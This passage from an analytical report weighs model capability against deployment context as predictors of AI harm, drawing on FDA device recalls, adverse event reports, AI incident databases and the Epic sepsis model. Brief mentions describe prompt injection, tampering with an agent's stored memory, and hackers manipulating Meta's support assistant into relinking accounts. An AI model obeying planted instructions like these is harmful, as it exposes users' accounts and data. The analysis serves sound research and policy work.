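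Lee and colleagues also report that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the figure for all 510(k) devices. The chance that a given device is recalled in its first year is much lower. Their survival estimates show 96.6% of devices without a recall after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. So about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and about 0.9% a year over the two after that. These estimates account for the many devices too new to have had a late recall, so the early peak is probably real. One would expect such a peak if hospitals were discovering faults that premarket review had missed.

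### What manufacturers give as the cause

Manufacturers have to investigate the cause of a recall. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng et al., 2025) reports the causes of 162 recalls among 878 AI devices. Software design caused 68 (42%), and manufacturers were still investigating another 37 (23%). Software design and faulty software changes together caused 46% of recalls, compared with 9% for other 510(k) devices. Use error was the stated cause of two recalls.

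These numbers can't show that the model matters more than the setting, because a recall is something a firm does to its product. If a tired technician enters the wrong patient weight, the manufacturer may decide that the product works as designed and that there is nothing to recall. Causes that belong to the setting, such as understaffing, therefore have little chance of appearing in recall data, however much harm they do. The manufacturer's own quality staff also identify most of the recorded causes, although the FDA checks their reasoning.

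"Software design" is also a poor stand-in for capability. It covers any fault in how a firm designed its program, including flipped images or a wrongly calculated dose, and such faults can occur with simple or advanced models. For most of them, a better-built product would have done less harm, so the recalls don't support the worry that harm rises as models become more capable.

### Why the recall shares differ

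Ren and colleagues found that 4.8% of AI devices had at least one recall, while Lee and colleagues found 6.3%. Among devices cleared by July 2023, the share was 5.8% (40 of 691). These figures differ partly because the devices were followed for different lengths of time. Every device in the group of 691 had been cleared at least 15 months before researchers checked the recall database in November 2024, while some devices in the other two groups had only a few months of follow-up or less.

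Longer follow-up can't explain the gap between 43 and 60 recalled devices, though. The two device lists end at about the same time and differ by 47 devices, and Lee and colleagues searched the recall records less than three months after the point where Ren and colleagues stopped. It is very unlikely that so few extra devices and so little extra time would add 17 recalled devices, so the two teams probably used different rules for matching recalls to devices.

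Counts of recalls vary even more, because one faulty component can affect several products. Lee and colleagues count each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, which gives 182 events for 60 devices, or about three each. The 40 recalled devices in the group of 691 had 113 recalls. Chen and colleagues excluded devices authorized through routes other than 510(k). None of these choices is wrong, but they mean that the difference between 4.8% in one paper and 6.3% in another reflects the researchers' methods and is not evidence of a trend.

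### Who has to report an injury

Reports of individual events go to a separate database, Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes must report when they suspect that a class II or III device contributed to a death or injury. A malfunction that could have led to a death or injury can also require a report. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors, patients and relatives.

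The FDA is now replacing MAUDE. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single database for all the products it regulates, and planned to add device reports by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, explains that reporting duties stay the same, but the FDA is dropping some of the codes that describe events and may change how it turns reports into database entries. A jump or drop in device reports in 2026 may therefore reflect the new system rather than a change in harm. The new database should allow longer comparisons, since it goes back to 1986 while MAUDE covers about the last ten years.

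### Device problems and use problems

The most detailed analysis of AI reports in MAUDE covers January 2015 to October 2021. It predates the spread of generative AI in hospitals and is best read as history, but it separates problems with a device from problems with its use, which later work seldom does. The researchers searched MAUDE for 508 devices that earlier lists had described as AI, and kept only the events where FDA documents or marketing material confirmed that the device used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices. Manufacturers reported 241 of these events.

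Two investigators classified every event independently and then agreed on a verdict, with a third settling disputes. They recorded the main problem and the consequences for the patient:

| Main problem | Reports | Reports with harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Use | 18 | 10 | 56% |

Device problems made up 93% of the reports, but use problems were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The use problems included wrong settings, badly positioned patients and using a device for something it could not do. In five cases, people having a heart attack used a consumer heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm. The monitor detects irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks, as its instructions explain. At least one of these people delayed seeking emergency care because of the reading.

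Most of the events (218, or 82%) involved problems with the data going into the device. In 203 of these, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault. Scanner arms moved without a command, parts broke or overheated, and scans stopped halfway. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 events, or 69% of all events. Only 25 events came mainly from an algorithm's errors, such as a wrong heart rate or a misplaced surgical screw. A better model might have prevented some of those 25, but it would not have prevented mechanical faults such as a loose scanner part.

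The mammography machine doesn't seem to distort the comparison of harm, although it accounts for 26 of the 43 harmful events, mostly extra X-ray exposure from repeated scans. About 14% of its reports described harm, close to the 13% for device problems as a whole.

Relabelling the disputed cases doesn't weaken the result either. Manufacturers have a motive to blame the user, and a heart monitor sold to the public should arguably make its limits harder to miss. Seven of the 18 use problems involved this kind of unsuitable use, and two of them led to harm. If all seven counted as device problems, eight of the 11 remaining use problems and 35 of the 255 device problems would have led to harm, and the ratio of the two rates would rise to about 5.3.

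The bigger weakness is in what people report. A malfunction can require a report even if nobody is hurt, but when a nurse enters a wrong setting and notices in time, there is often nothing to report because nothing malfunctioned. Harmless use errors are therefore probably much rarer in MAUDE than in hospitals. Suppose the database caught every other kind of event but only one in five harmless use errors. The true number of harmless use errors would then be 40 instead of eight, harm would follow 20% of use errors, and the ratio would fall from 4.2 to 1.5. The real ratio could still be well above 1, but an analyst shouldn't apply the 4.2 figure to other settings.

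### A few devices with most of the reports

Later reviews of MAUDE make it look even less like a sample of AI failures. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that about a quarter were possibly related to the AI. Roughly another third didn't contain enough information to tell, and in the rest the AI had no apparent part in the event.

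Cohen (2025), working with Boris Babic and others, examined reports on about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023 and found that most of the reports came from a very small number of devices. They concluded that the reporting system isn't good enough for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective. The 691 devices cleared by July 2023 show a similar pattern. Only 36 of them had any adverse event reports, 489 in all: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Some of the other 655 may be very safe, while others may have few users or users who don't report problems.

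Most of the recalled devices had no adverse event reports linked to them. Manufacturers recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports (39%) and 26 of the 655 without (4%). A report is therefore a useful warning sign, but an analyst who looked only at adverse events would have missed 26 of the 40 recalled devices. Some of the missing links are probably clerical, because many event reports don't include the approval number that would connect them to a particular device.

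Many errors go unreported because nobody recognises them. Harrison.ai's petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. Carey reports that the FDA disagreed, pointing out that a doctor reading a screening mammogram often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Finding such errors can require a comparison group, as in the kidney alert trial, and few AI devices have had one. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three had an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

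### The sinus navigation case

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) seems at first to offer what the databases lack, a before-and-after comparison of a product with and without AI. The investigation examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. The software identifies parts of a patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest safe path between two points that the surgeon picks.

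The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about the device in its roughly three years on the market before Acclarent changed the software. Seven were of malfunctions and one was of an injury. From then until November 2025, the FDA received at least 100 reports, and at least ten people were hurt. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery and are suing. One of them argues that the product was "arguably safer" before the software change. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and the device in 2024, told Reuters there was no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury.

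Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in roughly four, or from about 2.7 a year to about 25 a year, a ninefold rise. Higher sales could account for a good part of the increase. One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the device as a marketing tool. If the marketing worked, surgeons would have used the system in more operations, and reports would have risen even if each operation was as safe as before.

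Reporting habits may also have changed. Staff may be quicker to report problems with a product that is new and heavily advertised. Lawsuits make companies and hospitals more careful about paperwork, the device changed owners in 2024, and the FDA sometimes gets several reports about one incident. If operations rose fourfold and staff reported twice as large a share of problems, reports would rise eightfold with no change in safety. These multipliers are hypothetical, but neither is absurd for a product that was only three years old when AI was added.

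The device may still be at fault. A stroke is much harder to overlook than a software glitch, so reporting habits alone are less likely to explain the rise in injuries from one to at least ten. With numbers this small, growth in sales and chance could still explain it. It is also unclear whether the AI caused the reported errors. The system already tracked instruments before 2021, and the advertised AI feature plans a route, so the reports of wrong locations may concern a different part of the software. The AI or another change in the same update could have disturbed the tracking.

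To settle the question, an investigator would need the number of operations performed with each software version and the version number in every report. Hospitals that kept the old software for a while could serve as a comparison group. Integra would have most of this information or could get it, but the FDA's public reports don't include it. Even a clear answer would cover only one way of adding AI to one product, so it wouldn't show whether more capable AI does more harm.

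Reuters also found that the FDA received at least 1,401 reports about devices on its AI list between 2021 and October 2025, and that at least 115 of them (about 8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. These mentions are only allegations. For example, at least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and told Reuters that its device had missed one event and that some of the other reports came from problems with displaying data, but people outside the company can't easily check this.

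### What an analyst can test with these records

The recall studies are a somewhat weak test of whether a product's validation and the way people use it predict recalls and harm. In the study by Lee and colleagues, reported validation is associated with fewer recalls, and in MAUDE, use problems are associated with more harm per report. Both findings fit the idea that the circumstances of deployment matter. But the provider validates a device before anyone deploys it, so validation doesn't fit neatly under either use context or model capability.

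Neither recall study includes a measure of capability among its predictors, so neither can show whether capability predicts recalls. Such a measure would have been hard to include, because a program that finds lung nodules and one that estimates insulin doses have no test in common, and each can do only its own task. The FDA's list also didn't mark devices containing a large general-purpose model, though in 2025 the agency promised to explore ways of tagging them. The range of settings is narrow too. About 77% of the 691 devices cleared by July 2023 were for radiology, and all 691 were in the same legal risk class.

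A more modest test would compare devices that look for the same disease. The FDA's summaries give sensitivity, the share of true cases a device catches, for 166 of the 691 devices. If manufacturers disclosed how many installations they have, an analyst could check whether devices with higher sensitivity at clearance later had fewer recalls or adverse event reports per installation. This would compare performance on one task, which is closer to reliability than to capability, but it would still be the first direct evidence from these records on whether better models are safer.

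Evidence about the most capable models is likely to remain limited. Some products built on them may now skip FDA review and not appear in its recalls or device reports. For those that do count as devices, the FDA asked in August 2026 for comments on how to assess generative AI before sale and monitor it afterwards. If the agency decides to record which underlying model each device uses, researchers could eventually compare the same model across several medical tasks, and different models on the same task.

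## Reading AI incident databases

Manufacturers have to report suspected injuries from medical devices, but there is no such requirement for most other uses of AI. Researchers who want to count the harm from chatbots, driver-assistance software or hiring tools mostly use three public collections of incidents. Nearly all their cases come from news stories, so the collections depend on what journalists noticed and chose to cover.

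### How cases get in

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that began in 2020, lets anyone submit a report through a web form, and editors review each submission before adding it. It accepts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system seems to have played a part. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, each with one to 58 reports, for a total of 4,743 reports. Most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful, mainly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds.

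The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also relies on public submissions and human review. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that harms that build up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear.

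The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to gather news in many languages and group the stories into events, including hazards that haven't harmed anyone yet. Li and colleagues left the monitor out of their study because no person reviews its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three collections, removed duplicates and events without harm, and ended up with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 (68%) were only in the OECD monitor, so a study that pools the three collections mostly describes what the monitor's software picked up.

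Companies add very little to the news coverage. Allmendinger and colleagues checked US securities filings for 1,901 incidents and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them. The AI Incident Database has invited developers and deployers to respond to incidents since 2023, but Richards and colleagues found responses for just 5.8% of new incidents. Most incidents also have no published official investigation, which can reveal much more. Richards and colleagues describe how, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, a researcher could use the official findings to identify 24 separate sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural.

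### What a yearly total means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives the AI Incident Database's counts as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The total had stayed below 100 a year until 2022. The OECD monitor recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, almost as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The counts differ because the two collections find and define incidents differently, so an analyst shouldn't combine them into one series.

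These totals lack a denominator and are unstable. Our World in Data warns that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its counts for past years, so the 2025 figure will probably grow. Some incidents are also counted in the wrong year. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when a harm began and the date a database gave for it, the database's date was a median of 117 days later, and more than 485 days later in a quarter of cases.

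Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that some entries in the AI Incident Database cover a single harm, while others follow a news story that combined several related ones. Stanford HAI says that human review improves the records but slows additions, and that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The 55% rise from 2024 to 2025 could reflect more harm, more press interest in AI or more hours of editing, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

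### Three layers where harm can arise

Several studies sort incidents using a scheme that Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023 for evaluating the safety of generative AI. It has three layers:

- **Capability:** the system's own outputs and behaviour, including errors and biased results.
- **Human interaction:** the point where people use or meet the system, including deception, over-reliance and misuse.
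- **Systemic impact:** the wider systems that AI is part of, such as labour markets, institutions and the news.

In 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues place this case in the capability layer. In 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. Allmendinger and colleagues place this case in the human interaction layer. Changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80% would fit the systemic layer.

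The name "capability layer" is misleading for anyone comparing use context with capability. The layer covers whatever the system itself does wrong, including a crude program's failure at a simple task. A more capable model might have avoided many of the failures in this layer.

### Two studies with opposite results

Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm that their AI later causes, and they assigned a layer to each incident. Their layer counts cover 1,894 incidents and leave out seven whose kind of risk the companies had stopped disclosing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 incidents involving children and assigns each one a single primary failure.

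| Study | Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Capability | 1,107 | 58% |
| | Human interaction | 472 | 25% |
| | Systemic | 315 | 17% |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Deployment | 779 | 59% |
| | Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| | Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| | Privacy | 59 | 4% |

Advocates of rules for models could cite the first study and advocates of rules for uses the second, but both results depend heavily on which incidents the researchers included and how they sorted them.

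Allmendinger and colleagues could only use incidents involving companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which excluded most of their 9,001 incidents. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of those they could match to filings, partly because many reports of scams and deepfakes don't name the company whose AI was involved. AI safety failures and limitations account for 13% of all the incidents and 30% of the matched ones.

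A rough correction is to assume that no misuse belongs in the capability layer and that the other incidents split between the layers as they do in the company sample. The capability layer would then hold about 37% of all 9,001 incidents instead of 58%.

The company sample also omits private developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI appears in more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Both companies build some of the most capable models, so the sample is poorly suited to detecting an effect of capability.

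The child-safety sample leans the other way. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents. A case could qualify without a named company, and a credible risk of harm to a child could be enough, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues coded only harm that the reports said had occurred. Choosing incidents that involve children probably also raises the share of deployment failures, because a chatbot acceptable for adults can become a failure once children can access it.

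### How the coding rules change the answer

Allmendinger and colleagues chose the first layer at which harm occurred. The child-safety researchers chose the failure most directly involved in the reported harm. Their largest category, with 398 incidents (30%), was violation of contextual norms, which covers systems placed in settings where they don't meet expectations about safety or suitability for children. It counts as a deployment failure.

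For example, Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The child-safety researchers treat this mainly as a violation of contextual norms, not a defect in the model. Under the rules that Allmendinger and colleagues used, it would probably go in the capability layer, because the harm started with what the chatbot wrote. They put the threatening Gemini message, another case of a chatbot saying something it shouldn't have, in that layer.

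Li and colleagues have a category with almost the same name, failure to comply with contextual norms, but they treat it as a development problem and link it to the capability layer. Their category mainly covers systems that disappoint users, for example by producing gibberish, so the two categories contain different kinds of incident. Still, a different research team could reasonably have put some of the 398 child-safety incidents under model behaviour. If all 398 were reclassified this way, model behaviour would have 594 incidents (45%) and deployment 381 (29%), which would reverse the study's main result.

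Disagreement between coders is a less likely explanation for the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 code every incident and a smaller Claude model recode a tenth of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.73 and 0.80 for the layers. If the checked incidents had roughly the same mix of layers as the company sample, the two models assigned the same layer to about 85–89% of them. Even if every disagreement were a mistake in favour of the capability layer, that layer would still hold more than 40% of the incidents. Two models from one developer may share mistakes that this comparison can't detect, but the larger model's labels also closely matched a human coder's on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92 across all the labels.

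In the child-safety study, two people independently coded 150 incidents and reached 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement. Researchers usually want 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and the team describes its findings on failures as provisional. But the coders had most trouble telling violations of contextual norms from breaches of regulation, which both count as deployment failures, and improper use from malicious use, which both count as misuse. The totals for the four broad groups are therefore probably more reliable than the alpha suggests.

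### A bag of chips flagged as a gun

In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police arrived and handcuffed the student. The system made the mistake, but people turned it into an armed response, so the two studies might code the case differently.

The two studies' published rules agree on how to classify a wrong output that harms the person it concerns. Under the codebook that Allmendinger and colleagues used, it belongs in the capability layer. The child-safety researchers code it as a general robustness and reliability failure, which is part of their model behaviour group.

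But the agreement depends on the specific instruction about wrong outputs. Without it, a coder looking for the first layer at which harm occurred could reasonably choose human interaction, because the false alert didn't hurt anyone until the police acted on it.

The answer changes if the question is what made the error so serious. The child-safety researchers call the model's mistake ordinary and blame the severity on the escalation procedure. They list the lack of a human confirmation step before the armed response as a contributing failure, but their counts include only the primary failure. The case therefore counts towards model behaviour, even though the researchers respond to it by recommending that institutions assess the consequences of errors before using such systems.

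| Question | Answer for the weapons detector |
|---|---|
| At which layer did harm first occur? | Capability |
| Which failure was most directly involved? | Robustness, a model failure |
| What made the error serious? | The escalation procedure, part of the setting |

A made-up example shows why the third question matters to a school. Suppose a detector raises ten false alarms a year and armed police respond to every one. A better model that halves the false alarms would cut armed responses to five a year. If the school instead kept the old model and had a guard check the camera image before police were called, and the guard caught nine in ten false alarms, there would be one a year. Doing both would leave one every two years. A coder who recorded "model failure" would be right about where the error started, but the guard might still be the cheaper and more effective fix.

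### Other ways of sorting the cases

Li and colleagues read 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They recorded every failure that contributed to an incident, so one incident can fall into several groups. They found problems with how people used the system in 301 incidents (60%), with development and evaluation in 118 (24%), with design in 112 (22%) and with release in nine (2%). Li and colleagues link development problems to the capability layer, so that layer covers only about 24% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 58% of the company-linked incidents under the same scheme.

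Much of the difference comes from malicious use, which appeared in 198 of the 499 incidents and often involved deepfakes. It was the most common failure in systems that produce images, audio or video, while hallucination, where a model presents false claims as fact, was prevalent in systems that produce text.

Recording several failures per incident keeps information that would be lost with a single code. When AI-generated falsehoods ended up in court, Li and colleagues coded both the hallucination and the user's failure to check it, since the harm required both. One weakness of their approach is that they assumed harm had occurred when reports didn't say. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong.

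Hoffmann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six mechanisms of harm. The intentional ones are systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which is an unintended consequence of using a system in a particular setting. She derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents and tested them on a random sample of 200. The weapons detector could be classed as an AI failure or a failure of human oversight, and Hoffmann acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once.

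Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm so far correlates "only weakly" with model capabilities, pointing to many harms from single-purpose systems. In one case, antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" so that Google's image search would show them to people who searched for that phrase. Cases like this show that harm doesn't require a powerful general-purpose model, and that a rule based on training compute would miss such systems. But they can't establish a weak correlation without capability scores for the systems involved and some idea of how often similar systems caused no harm. She notes that outsiders usually can't tell which model a harmful system contains.

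*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) seems to provide a stronger number for the same argument. It tested a well-known ranking of security risks in products built on language models against 6,639 incidents. Three language models sorted the incidents, and 2,394 (36%) involved no weakness in a language model. Lambros and Wilson describe these as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition errors and discriminatory hiring tools.

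That description can't fit most of the 2,394 incidents without a language-model weakness. Only 342 of the labelled incidents came from AIAAIC, and the rest came from three databases of software vulnerabilities. At least 2,052 of them must therefore be vulnerability records, which an automated search may have picked up just because they mentioned AI or machine learning. Lambros and Wilson attribute the large share to the way they collected the data. The figure doesn't show that a third of AI harm has nothing to do with language models.

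Lambros and Wilson's comparison of the incident data with expert opinion is more useful. Security practitioners ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, as the top risk, but it ranked 12th in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies already defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public. Tampering with an AI agent's stored memory ranked fourth among experts and 16th in the incident data, probably because the threat is too new to have produced many recorded incidents. Harms that only recent models make possible will look rare in any collection of past incidents, which biases the evidence against capability as a predictor of harm.

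### What the codes leave out

All of these schemes record where somebody saw a failure, but none includes the model's capability score, its training compute, or a count of uses. The 58% in one study and the 59% in the other are shares of recorded incidents, so they can't show how likely harm is in a given setting or with a given model.

Use context is much better documented than model capability. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook has fields for the sector, the people harmed, whether the use matched the provider's stated purpose, and whether a person could review or stop the system's action. Its "capability" field describes the type of task, such as detecting, forecasting or generating, so a basic camera program and an advanced multimodal model could both get the code "detect".

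MIT's incident tracker, which uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, has the same imbalance. It puts 5% of incidents in the EU AI Act's prohibited category and 26% in its high-risk category. News stories usually include enough detail about how people used a system to attempt this classification, but rarely enough to tell whether the model was above the Act's compute threshold.

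With such data, a regression could have dozens of variables for context and none for capability, so context would look like the better predictor whatever capability's real effect. An analyst could partly fill this gap by matching named products and dates to the model versions companies offered at the time, then looking up their test scores. But Allmendinger and colleagues found a start date for the harm in only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents, and stories about famous chatbots are more likely to name the product. The matched cases would therefore be a skewed sample, although still better than having no measure of capability.

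### Fields a database would need

Most of the missing information exists somewhere, usually inside the companies that provide or deploy the system.

| Field | Why it is needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version of every model involved | To group incidents that share a model | System provider |
| Test scores and training compute of each version | To measure capability | Model provider or outside testers |
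| Error rate on this task in this setting | To separate reliability from capability | Deployer |
| Number of uses or people affected in the same period | To calculate a rate | Deployer or system provider |
| Task, users, people affected and checks on the output | To describe use context | Deployer |
| Every contributing failure, in order | To apply different coding rules to the same case | Investigator |
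| Harm that occurred, and harm that could have | To separate incidents from hazards | Investigator |
| How the case reached the database | To judge which cases are missing | Database editors |

Existing collections include some of these fields. CSET's harm framework separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and Allmendinger and colleagues record who supplied the component that failed, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's product. The child-safety study doesn't code the provider, the deployer or how a case became public, but its researchers want future versions to include all three.

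Listing every contributing failure in order would have settled much of the disagreement between the two studies. An analyst could then count the first failure, the last one or all of them, and see how much the choice changed the answer.

For the Baltimore case, a full record would include the detector's software version, its sensitivity setting and its false alarm rate at that school. It would also include the number of students the cameras had monitored that year, who received the alert, whether anyone looked at the image, and how long it took someone to call the police. With the same fields from other schools using the detector, an investigator could compare schools that required a human check with those that didn't. To assess the model, the investigator could compare schools running newer and older versions of the software.

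Companies that refuse to disclose their total usage could instead report, with each incident, a few randomly chosen harmless uses from the same period. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design, and they use it when following a whole population would be too expensive. If four in five harmful uses involved an unchecked output, but only one in five harmless uses did, an analyst could estimate how much riskier unchecked outputs were without knowing total usage. The same comparison would work for capability scores. Either comparison would need a truly random sample of harmless uses and a reliable way of finding harmful ones, and news reports provide neither.

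The main obstacle is limited access to the data. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Regulators could collect the model and usage fields on the same form and publish totals by model and setting, without naming the people harmed or revealing any one company's sales.

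## Comparing cases that share a model or a setting

Until regulators publish counts by model and setting, an analyst can look for pairs of cases that differ in only one of the two. If the same program runs in two hospitals and works badly in only one, its capability can't explain the difference. This comparison requires neither a capability score nor a full list of settings. Pooled counts are less informative because they mix weak models in clinics with strong models in offices, so either factor could explain a gap between groups.

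Comparing cases that share a model gives no information about the effect of capability, so the analyst also needs cases where the setting stays the same and the model changes. Something else nearly always changes as well, such as the definition of harm, the software version or the model's instructions. A comparison is less reliable when these other changes might have large effects.

### The argument that safety is not a model property

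Narayanan and Kapoor's March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil gives a reason to expect the setting to matter more. Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the danger is in the file, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer who wants a model to refuse every phishing email therefore has to make it refuse emails in general, including honest marketing.

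Other kinds of misuse work the same way. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist might ask concerns ordinary biology. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. In each case the attacker withholds the facts that make the request harmful, so the model can't decide correctly however well it is trained. Stricter training makes it refuse more innocent requests. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should operate where attackers use the output, as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses do. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is bad legal or medical advice.

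The argument shows that a model often can't tell good requests from bad ones, but not that capability is a poor predictor of harm. A stronger model might write more convincing phishing emails, so fraud could rise with capability even though no model can recognise it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for this, since they want testers to give early warning when models can automate a complex cyberattack, and that warning would depend on measuring capability.

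The best counterargument is that some outputs, most clearly sexual images of children, do harm in almost any setting. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that exception and add another, copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

Sexual images of adults who haven't consented are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor first called these an exception too, then withdrew the example after a reader's comment, because a model can't know whether the person agreed. They still think a ban on all nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, because it costs legitimate users much less than a ban on emails would. So much of the disagreement comes down to the cost of a blanket refusal. Refusing a whole type of request is worthwhile if

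share of requests that are harmful × average harm > share that are legitimate × average value

Suppose one in 10,000 requests to write an email leads to a fraud that costs $1,000, and an honest email is worth $1 to its sender. Refusing all these requests would prevent an average of ten cents of harm per request and lose about a dollar of value. Suppose also that half of all requests to undress a person in a photo lack consent, and each of those does $1,000 of harm. Refusing them all is worthwhile unless the legitimate half are worth more than $1,000 each. These numbers are invented, but only a huge error in them would reverse either result.

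Even where a blanket refusal is right, the reason may have little to do with capability. A fairly weak image generator can produce abuse images, so a rule against such images should cover weak models as well as strong ones.

### One sepsis alert in many hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a program that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Researchers usually judge such a program by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who has sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

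Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

The program appears to have worked where its developer tested it and failed elsewhere, but the developer and the researchers also measured its performance differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers,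 said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition.

The definition of sepsis alone can change the result a lot. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's program on 198,494 hospital visits in one Massachusetts health system. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. That 0.09 spread is roughly half to two-thirds of the drop at Michigan. It comes from a different version of the program, so it is only a rough guide, but the setting probably isn't responsible for the whole drop.

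Other outside tests of the first version support a real effect of the setting. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found a pooled AUC of 0.65 across 922,754 patients. Almost none of the variation between hospitals came from chance, though in samples this large even small differences would stand out from chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

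The cleanest comparison is between departments of the same hospitals. Dutta and colleagues kept the program, the definition of sepsis and the health system the same, and measured how well the program's scores predicted sepsis within eight hours. The AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis may be harder to pick out in intensive care because the patients there are sicker, but the patients are part of the use context. This is good evidence that the setting changes reliability, but weaker evidence about harm, because neither team counted the injuries or deaths that the program caused or prevented.

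### A better alert in the same hospitals

The second version of Epic's sepsis model combines many decision trees, and each health system can tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had switched to it. The old version kept calculating scores in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. The hospitals changed which version triggered the alerts but not how staff worked.

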